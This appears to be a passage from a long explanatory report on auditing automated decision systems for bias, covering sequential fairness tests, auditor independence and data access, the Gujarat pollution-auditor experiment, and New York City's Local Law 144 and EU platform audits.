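| 1 percentage point | 1,800 | Just over two weeks |
| 2 percentage points | 7,200 | About two months |

This version tests only for a disparity against group Y. To cover both directions, Chugg and colleagues run two games at once and raise the alarm when either stake reaches 40.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found the same pattern with a different sequential test. They audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and tolerated a 5-point gap between men and women. The test needed about 190 predictions on average when the real gap was 17 points, and about 2,350 when it was 9 points. At 9 points, a quarter or more of the runs ended without a verdict. Unlike the betting test's stopping limits,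 theirs have no exact false-alarm guarantee.

Verdicts near the limit can also change for other reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models with different numerical settings. The margin of error included the 5-point limit for 17 of the 60 pass-or-fail verdicts. Six of those 17 changed, and none of the other 43 did. An auditor therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided", for results close to the limit. A stake below 20 is not a pass either. To certify that the gap is within the tolerance, the auditor needs a separate test that could have shown the opposite.

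No formula can determine the tolerance, so someone has to choose it. Whoever sets it at one percentage point is deciding that the agency need not explain up to 400 extra suspensions a year among group Y's 40,000 claims.

### Which measure, and which groups?

One model that Pitsiorlas and colleagues examined had been trained to predict high incomes equally often for men and women, and the rates differed by only 0.4 points. Among people who actually had high incomes, however, the rates of correct prediction for men and women differed by 32 points. With a 5-point tolerance, the model would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

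Roy and colleagues suggest starting from the harm each kind of error does. A patient can die if software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, misses the case, so they would compare how often it misses real cases in each group. At the benefits agency, the worst harm falls on honest people who lose their payments. The natural measure is the share of honest claimants whom the software flags, but calculating it requires people to reopen files. A sensible compromise is to run the betting test on all flags, which takes almost no effort, and to use a slower test for the errors found in a random sample.

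Each additional group tested adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tried 40 combinations of age, district and nationality at the 5% level could expect two false alarms from perfectly fair software. In the betting test, the auditor can play a separate game for each comparison and multiply the alarm level by the number of games. With four comparisons, the level rises from 20 to 80, but the number of pairs needed to find the agency's disparity rises only from about 800 to 1,200. When there are dozens of groups, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it reports. This makes real disparities easier to find but lets some false alarms through.

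The alarm level should also depend on what happens after an alarm. If an official only reopens 50 files, a level of 20 is reasonable. If the software is shut down, the agency might prefer 100, which limits the false-alarm chance to 1%. For groups X and Y, this would add about four days to the average wait. For a small minority group, it could add months, during which the harm would continue.

### Who fixes the rules, and when?

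All these choices have to be made before anyone sees the data. An auditor who already knows that group Y's flag rate is 3 points higher could set the tolerance at 2 or at 4, depending on whether they want an alarm. The agency has an interest in the result, so it should not set the tolerance alone. A legislature or regulator is better placed to set it, after hearing from claimants. The auditor can choose λ and do the calculations. They could publish the whole plan before the first claim, including what the agency must do if the alarm sounds.

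Even careful researchers can depart from such plans. Xu registered the time periods, the tolerance and the hypotheses before downloading the individual loan records, but the paper's main alarm is a different test from the one used in the registered analysis.

Publishing everything about an audit lets the organisation plan around it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports its own figures to an auditor who verifies only some of them. When the company knew which reports the auditor would check, it gave honest figures in those and false ones in the rest, and the auditor saw no discrepancy. Keeping randomly chosen audit dates secret removed this advantage.

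A company can also make a false figure harder to detect by reporting on a small sample. Suppose it reports a rate of 40% when the truth is 35%. The margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 cases, so the auditor can see that the figure is wrong, but it is nearly 10 points with 100 cases, so the auditor cannot tell. Burnat and Davidson therefore flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases. They simulated an invented company, so their results do not show how common such tricks are. An auditor can still block both easily by publishing the rules and the minimum sample while keeping the dates secret.

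### Who uses these tests?

Companies already use tests that allow results to be checked continuously, mostly to compare versions of a website. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe one that Adobe offers its business customers, and report trying it on thousands of real experiments. Audits of automated decisions are further behind. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) says that nobody had yet used such methods to judge whether an organisation has enough evidence that its system is under control. Rao and colleagues report that one participant at the NIST workshops complained that uncertainty in monitoring results is "in fact, ignored". *From Awareness to Action* (2026) reports a survey in which 81% of public-health researchers said they did little or no monitoring of fairness.

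Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *FairMon* that existing monitoring software was not designed for fairness. They offer a program that calculates and displays fairness measures as decisions arrive.

The most realistic trial comes from InfoJobs, a Spanish job site. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system built there that can compare groups without showing the company any candidate's sensitive data. A demonstration version processed 1.78 million applications for 8,429 jobs in about 46 minutes, which is fast enough for regular checks.

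Sample size is a bigger obstacle. The average job in the trial had about 211 applications, far too few to tell a 5% shortlisting rate from an 8% one. Combining jobs with the same title gives about 3,200 applications on average, but it can hide opposite biases at different employers. The companies involved wanted the system to show how many candidates a valid comparison needs and when a gap should trigger an alert. He et al. leave the alert threshold to regulators, industry and civil society. They add that a court could still find discrimination where a measure shows none, or accept a disadvantage that the employer can justify.

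Their design lets users follow each measure over time, but it proposes ordinary margins of error, which are reliable only for a single look. The problem of repeated looks therefore returns. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors that are probably right at any one moment from monitors whose results over time are probably all correct. A recruiter who checks the dashboard every morning and acts on the first bad result needs the second kind. Its margins are wider, so real disparities will take longer to detect.

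## Who should audit, and with what access?

A statistical test is of little use if the auditor gets the wrong data or cannot report the result. Access to the right data and freedom to report both depend largely on who the auditor is. The benefits agency could use its own internal auditors or hire an outside firm. A regulator could inspect the agency, and researchers or journalists could study the software without an invitation.

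| Auditor | What they can usually see | Whom they answer to | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Nearly everything, including staff and internal messages | The organisation's board | Usually nothing without permission |
| Auditors the organisation hires | What the contract allows | The client | What the contract allows |
| Regulators | What the law lets them demand | Parliament and the courts | Their findings, minus confidential material |
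| Researchers and journalists | Public records, and what they can learn by using the system or talking to people it affected | Their employers, funders and readers | Almost anything, at their own legal risk |

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) surveyed 152 people in auditing and related work, including 56 who had worked on an audit. No internal auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of hired auditors and 50% of independent ones did. These figures are rough, because none of the three groups had more than 16 people. Few audits reach the public. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven provided any documentation and only four provided any results. Several said that agreements with clients prevented them from sharing this information.

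The label "third-party audit" can mislead, because it doesn't show who paid for the audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the organisation. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, also use it for a supposedly independent body that a company engages, such as the non-profit that assessed Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. The hiring-software company pymetrics promoted a "third-party audit" that it had funded and that several of its employees had co-authored. HireVue, another hiring-software company, hired the audit firm ORCAA and then made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

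A hired auditor has a reason to please the client. Raji and colleagues collect evidence of this from other industries. Car owners tend not to return to emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Replacing the auditor every few years might help, but each new one has to learn the system, and studies of mandatory rotation have had mixed results.

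Internal auditors know the system best, but their employer can silence them. Raji and colleagues say Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes some protection for auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models. The head of audit would report directly to the board, and staff who moved from a technical team would have to wait before auditing its work. The company could also bring in outside specialists for particular audits and let only its own auditors handle the most sensitive material. This is only a proposal, and a board may want a product launched as much as the managers do. At the benefits agency, internal auditors would be well placed to check the flags every month, but claimants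 would have to trust their results.

Regulators can have strong legal powers but too few people to use them. Raji and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration largely relied on companies' own test results when it assessed medical AI. Outsiders have sometimes noticed what public bodies missed. For years, NIST's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. NIST began measuring them after an independent audit, Gender Shades, and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

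But companies can easily obstruct outside auditors. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements, and the German group AlgorithmWatch stopped a project studying Instagram under pressure from the company.

### What each kind of access can answer

An independent auditor without access may learn less than an internal one who has it. At the benefits agency, the main kinds of access would answer different questions:

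| Access | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: the auditor submits cases and sees the results | Does the score rise if only the postcode changes? | How often this happens to real claimants |
| Decision data: totals or individual records | Does the software flag group Y more often, and are more of those flags wrong? | Why |
| Model internals | How does the software calculate the score, and which inputs matter most? | Whether officials use the score as intended |
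| Documents and staff | Who set the threshold, and what did they know? | Whether the software works as the documents describe |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for a useful audit, because they provide evidence about the actual system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors often need more. A query can reveal a fault, but an auditor can rarely send enough queries to show that there are no others. If the agency's software used 20 yes-or-no inputs, an auditor sending 1,000 queries a second could try every combination in about 17 minutes, but with 40 inputs this would take about 35 years.

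An auditor who can see inside the model can calculate which changes to the input would move the score most, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues draw mostly on research into image and language models, and they acknowledge that methods for interpreting these models' internals are imperfect. The internals of simpler software can be much more informative. If the fraud score is a sum of points, for example, the auditor can read the whole rule.

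To find out what happened to real people, an auditor needs decision data, though totals are sometimes enough. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how, in 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax authority's software for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. The institute saw only counts of right and wrong decisions for each group, and could not query the model or read individual files. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

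Individual records let an auditor look for causes and compare smaller groups, but incomplete records can hide a problem. Zaccour and colleagues trained models on public data about 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income New Yorkers, then simulated audits of the models with increasingly poor data. When the auditor had to run incomplete records through the model, a single missing input could hide a large racial disparity if it was important. With the New York data, the results became unreliable when only two or three of the least important inputs were missing.

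The auditor can avoid this problem if the records include the software's original decisions. At the benefits agency, the auditor should therefore ask for the logged scores as well as the claimants' data. The simulations covered only yes-or-no predictions, and the auditor in them always knew the right answers and everyone's race, whereas real auditors often know neither.

Auditors can learn from documents and interviews how people manage a system's risks. Gomez and colleagues distinguish documents that set out how an organisation intends to control a risk from evidence of what its staff do, such as incident records and interviews. An auditor who sees only the statements of intent can judge a safeguard's design but not whether it works. The credit-reporting company Equifax had policies on security risks in 2017, but it left a known weakness unrepaired and attackers used it.

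### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets. Financial auditors manage the same risk through confidentiality clauses, training and penalties for breaches. Confidentiality clauses can protect a model's details without hiding the audit's findings. HireVue's non-disclosure agreement covered the report itself, so it is hard to defend as protection for the technology.

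The security objection is more serious for the most capable AI models, because a thief who copied one could misuse it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's own servers through a restricted connection, so that the model never leaves. Auditors could first write and test their programs on a mock version. Instead of connecting remotely, they could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. An auditor who received sufficiently detailed answers through the connection might still be able to reconstruct the model, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests.

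Some companies have already tried limited access. OpenAI, for example, let the research organisation Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of two models for a set period and capped how much it could request. The benefits agency has less reason to worry about theft of its model than about fraudsters learning the rule or someone leaking claimants' records.

Privacy rules can also make organisations reluctant to share data. One solution is differential privacy, which adds a small random error to each published total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. In the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, this rarely changed an audit's conclusion. At a setting that worked even with 1,000 people, the typical error in a count is about two. An error of two makes no practical difference to group Y's 3,200 flags, but for the minority that makes 100 claims a month and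 receives eight flags, it would change the rate from 8% to 6% or 10%.

Another option is synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, but these did much worse in the simulations. Whenever the real data contained a disparity, the synthetic data understated it, and one widely used method suggested equal treatment no matter how large the real gap was. An organisation could therefore hand over such data in good faith and still get a better result than it deserved. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a 2025 summary of the same researchers' work, recommends secure environments in which auditors can analyse real records remotely. It also recommends that organisations publish at least basic totals, in addition to providing this access.

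### How an organisation can get a clean result

An organisation that chooses the data for an audit can pass it without falsifying anything. Suppose the agency's software flags 5% of claims from group X in every district. In group Y, it flags 17% of the 10,000 claims from one district and 5% of the 30,000 claims from the others, which makes 3,200 flags, or 8% overall. If the agency leaves that one district out because, perhaps truthfully, its records are moving to a new computer, both groups have a rate of 5% and the audit finds no disparity.

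Advance notice of a test also helps those being audited. A provider can tune its software to familiar test cases, and people change their behaviour. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. At the benefits agency, an official who normally spends 40 seconds on a flag might spend ten minutes on it during audit week.

Unannounced tests reduce this problem, but they don't suit every purpose. Research on nursing homes found that surprise visits gave better information about quality of care, while announced visits could be better for identifying organisational problems. The agency's auditor could schedule interviews but test decisions without warning. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, the auditor could send test cases through the agency's ordinary connection so the provider cannot easily pick them out.

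The auditor should also choose real cases from the live system. If the agency publishes a daily root for its log, the auditor can wait for the root and then pick claim numbers at random. The agency would have to produce those entries exactly as it logged them, and it couldn't have known beforehand which ones to alter.

Finally, the auditor has to confirm that the tested version is the one in use. They can run a random sample of logged claims through the copy they received, with the original inputs and settings, and compare the new scores with the logged ones. If the copy gives a different score for one claim in 20, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Some models give slightly different scores for the same input, so the auditor must first measure this normal variation. The comparison is also reliable only if nobody has falsified the log.

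### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order required many polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

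Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
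3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. Auditors in the more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and those in the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, an air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audits, plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

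Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. Higher pay without back-checks would leave auditors free to take bribes. Back-checks without random assignment would still let a lenient auditor attract clients, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work. A non-randomised comparison between the two years suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit.

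According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in a revised scheme dated January 2015. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also allow auditors to accept work assigned by a company. *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, a 2025 report by Mongabay India, notes that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create.

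### Would the same system work for software?

The conflict of interest is much the same. A firm that wants repeat business from the benefits agency has a reason to overlook the 1.6-fold difference in flag rates, even if no one asks it to. Policymakers have not always tried to remove this incentive. Raji and colleagues note that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, let platforms choose and pay their "independent" auditors, and that a New York City proposal on hiring software did not specify who would choose the auditors.

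Back-checks could be more precise for software audits than for smoke measurements, because a second auditor with the same records and model version can recalculate group Y's flag rate and should get exactly the same answer. But two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a particular flag was wrong. If pay depended on their agreement, auditors might learn to guess what the second reviewer would decide. Linking pay only to figures that can be recalculated would be safer. Auditors' judgement could be checked in other ways, such as tests with planted flaws.

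A 20% back-check rate might also be too low for AI auditors. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports, the chance of at least one back-check would be about 96%. An AI auditor might complete only three audits a year, which would reduce that chance to about 49%. For a similar deterrent, a regulator would have to check two audits in three.

Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, more audit firms wanted to join the experiment than it needed, and they all measured the same pollutants with standard methods. An auditor assigned to a fraud model, however, might need months to understand the data. A regulator could make each random assignment last several years, so that the auditor has time to learn the system but cannot be dismissed for a bad report. The scheme would also need permanent funding, perhaps from a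 levy on deployers, because the pool that paid the Gujarat auditors came from money raised for the study.

The plants had a strong reason to respond to honest audits because Gujarat's regulator could close them or have their electricity cut off. The researchers found that it often imposed penalties when it had evidence of a violation. If a regulator could not make the benefits agency change its software, a better-paid and more independent auditor might report wrong suspensions more accurately without reducing their number.

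## What have legally required audits produced?

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Since July 2023, employers there, including city agencies, may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool, but it does not have to act on the results.

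New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. These ratios compare the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores candidates, the share that scores above the median.

An impact ratio based on how many people score above the median can miss a large disparity, because employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 255 men and 245 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 33 of them are men and 17 are women, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.52.

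The law sets no minimum ratio, not even the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 still complies. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that publication was meant to let candidates avoid unfair tools, which would give employers and software companies a reason to improve them. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, but other bodies enforce those, mainly the city's Commission on Human Rights and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

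### Null compliance

In the law's first months, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, even though these numbers look very low. Some may not use such tools. Others may have emailed the notice to candidates, put the audit on an obscure page, or still be looking for an auditor. An employer can also decide that the law does not cover its tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their own procedures.

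Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law. Under a similar law, a benefits agency could say that its officials' judgement counts for more than the software's score, and outsiders would not know if an official had spent only 40 seconds on a file.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and bad figures in a published audit could help the plaintiffs. No federal rule protects employers that publish such figures to comply with a city law. The employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not apply to them, which may partly explain why nearly all the published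 ratios were above 0.8.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on civil rights. The city kept no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some software companies that published audits of their own products. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although not all such software falls under the law.

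In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being low, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios could be chance results in small groups. All of them came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing all men with all women. In 41% of the sets of results with low ratios, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

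Some audits contained little information about the tool's real effects. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real candidates, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. The law allows test data when there are too few real records. One auditor produced the scores with a random-number generator, which will give every large group about the same result however biased the tool is. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

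Real records can also mislead, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can even publish an audit that includes no data on its own candidates. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington about tools from HireVue. The law may permit this, but a candidate at JetBlue could not tell how well the figures reflected hiring at JetBlue. Pooling data from different jobs can mislead in a similar way. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

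An impact ratio compares each group with the most favoured group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these came from the way one audit firm combined data. The formula also treats being selected as a good outcome, but two other tools, one of them a plagiarism detector, selected candidates who were under suspicion. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it applied the formula to its fraud flags, and group X, which the software flags less often, would appear disadvantaged.

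It is hard to tell from the annual audits whether a tool is getting better or worse. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors seemed to use data from the same period as the first audit. Without a version number, readers often could not tell whether the tool had changed. Some organisations also posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one.

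Despite these problems, some companies made broad claims. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

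### When nobody knows who the applicants are

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for a large majority in several. The law requires the employer to publish the number of applicants with missing information but lets the auditor leave them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. If x applicants of unknown sex or race all belonged to one group, that group's true selection rate would lie between two limits:

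selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here "selected" and "applied" count only people known to be in the group. The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most favoured group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 30 applicants have not stated their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the possible range is:

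| Assumption about the 30 | Lowest rate for women | Highest rate for women | Range of the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are women | 45/130 = 35% | 75/130 = 58% | 0.69 to 1.15 |
| A third are women, as among the other applicants | 45/110 = 41% | 55/110 = 50% | 0.82 to 1.00 |

Gerchick and colleagues examined these ratios and found that the lower limit fell below 0.8 for 70% of them under the first assumption and 28% under the second. They think it unlikely that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, but they also doubt that applicants who don't disclose their group resemble those who do. The percentages show how often a ratio below 0.8 can't be ruled out from the published figures, and they aren't estimates of how many tools discriminate.

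The employer already knows how many of the 30 the tool selected, and it could narrow the range by publishing that figure, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the figure were 12, the ratio would have to lie between 0.72 and 1.11, however the 30 divided into men and women. That range is only slightly narrower, so an auditor who needs a firm answer would have to persuade more applicants to state their sex.

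### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

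Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and produced the HireVue reports with matching results. They add that the 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell University and the ACLU. Every company on the lists had published an audit, so the department could not have found an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

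The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received two over the whole period. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline by calling with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. But if real complaints failed to reach the department at the same rate, two recorded complaints would mean that people made only about eight, so misrouting alone does not explain the low number. Candidates who never receive a notice may not know that software assessed them, and even those who do receive one cannot see how the software treated other people.

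The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, check that companies repeat their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. Without that study or process, the department has little basis for saying that violations are rare.

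In June 2025, Commissioner Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for Local Law 144. She described its approach as "education-first". Her successor, Samuel Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission and has taken a tougher line. His testimony in May, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), did not mention Local Law 144. It covered cases involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, and reported that the department was authorised to employ 561 people, more than ever before.

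More enforcement may follow. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) said that algorithmic decisions were one of the department's early priorities and that the department had a new research and analytics division. It advised companies to list the hiring tools they use. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department with its own online complaints portal. The bill is in committee, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026).

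### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a much broader audit. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks that its systems pose to children, elections and fundamental rights.

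Unlike an auditor in New York, the European auditor must give a verdict: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the verdict is anything but positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to explain how it will make them or justify not making them. The company must later publish the auditor's report and its own response. In New York, an employer does not have to explain its impact ratio to anyone, even if the ratio is as low as 0.3.

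However, an auditor's judgment of a platform's risks is harder to check than an impact ratio. Anyone with the same hiring records can recalculate the ratio, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a video platform has done enough to protect teenagers.

Auditors also have few established methods for testing the platform from the inside. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on auditing such systems. Most, if not all, of the methods in this research were designed for outsiders. Researchers have used them to discover unexpected harms, identify which factors influence an algorithm, examine how a site's design steers its users, and measure how much an algorithm contributes to a particular risk. Auditors under the Act should have access to the company's systems, including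 its test environments, and Panigutti and colleagues consider this access necessary for a valid audit. For example, an auditor could run the same feed with and without a particular recommendation rule, which an outside researcher usually cannot do.

### Are such laws worth having?

The best argument for New York's law is that people can now read the audits. HireVue once made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing an audit of its software. Under Local Law 144, researchers could compare several employers' reports on HireVue's tools and notice the matching results. Public audits also let the Comptroller's staff check the department's work. Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating a market for auditors and increasing public information about hiring software, but conclude that nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination.

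Many of the faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard machine-readable format, version numbers, and a requirement to keep old reports online. These changes would mostly affect how employers publish figures they already have. Other recommendations, such as covering age and disability and giving auditors greater access to the software, would be harder to carry out.

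Whether to set a pass mark is harder to decide. Without one, an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. But software companies could tune their tools to meet a pass mark, and auditors could choose the data that gave the best result. A tool could also pass at the median and still exclude most women from interviews. The law could instead require an employer with a low ratio to explain it and say what it will do, much as Europe requires of platforms. This would allow for small groups in which the ratio is low by chance.

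Employers object mainly to the scope and burden of AI laws. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, presented the US Chamber of Commerce's view of a package of newer AI bills before the City Council. He argued that broad definitions could cover routine office software, that businesses cannot estimate their costs before the rules exist, and that small firms would struggle with requirements that vary from place to place. The complaint about unclear rules also has some merit for Local Law 144. The city went through two rounds of rule-making and delayed the start twice, and the law does not say whether a "violation" means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

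But a narrow definition also causes problems. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a hiring tool. Whether the definition covers a tool depends on how each employer says it weighs the software's output. The city could ask every employer that uses software to score or reject candidates to file a short declaration, and those that consider themselves exempt would explain why. The city would then know which employers to question, and exempt employers would not have to pay for an audit.

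Pooled data is also easier to justify for small employers than for large ones. A firm with 60 applicants a year cannot calculate a meaningful impact ratio from its own records, because distinguishing a 5% selection rate from an 8% one requires about 1,060 people in each group. Sharing an audit with other users of the same tool costs less and gives a more reliable figure for the tool, though not for the firm's own cut-off. A large employer has enough applicants to audit its own decisions, and the law could require that.

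## Do audits find harms that are really there?

New York's published audits cannot show how much discrimination they missed, because nobody knows how much there was to find. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an audit's detection rate for any system in use. An auditor who finds four serious faults in the benefits agency's software has a detection rate of 100% if there were only four, but 20% if there were twenty.

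False alarms are easier to catch, because a second auditor can examine the finding. Nobody can examine a finding that was never made.

### What the reviews cover

Reviews of the research don't supply the missing count. For *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalists, campaign groups, governments, consultants and law firms. They examined what happened after an audit rather than whether its findings were right. Only some audits led anyone to change or answer for a system, and the effect of academic ones was often unclear. The researchers searched computing conferences but not general journals such as *Science*, so they missed one of the best-known audits in the field, Obermeyer's study of the health-cost algorithm.

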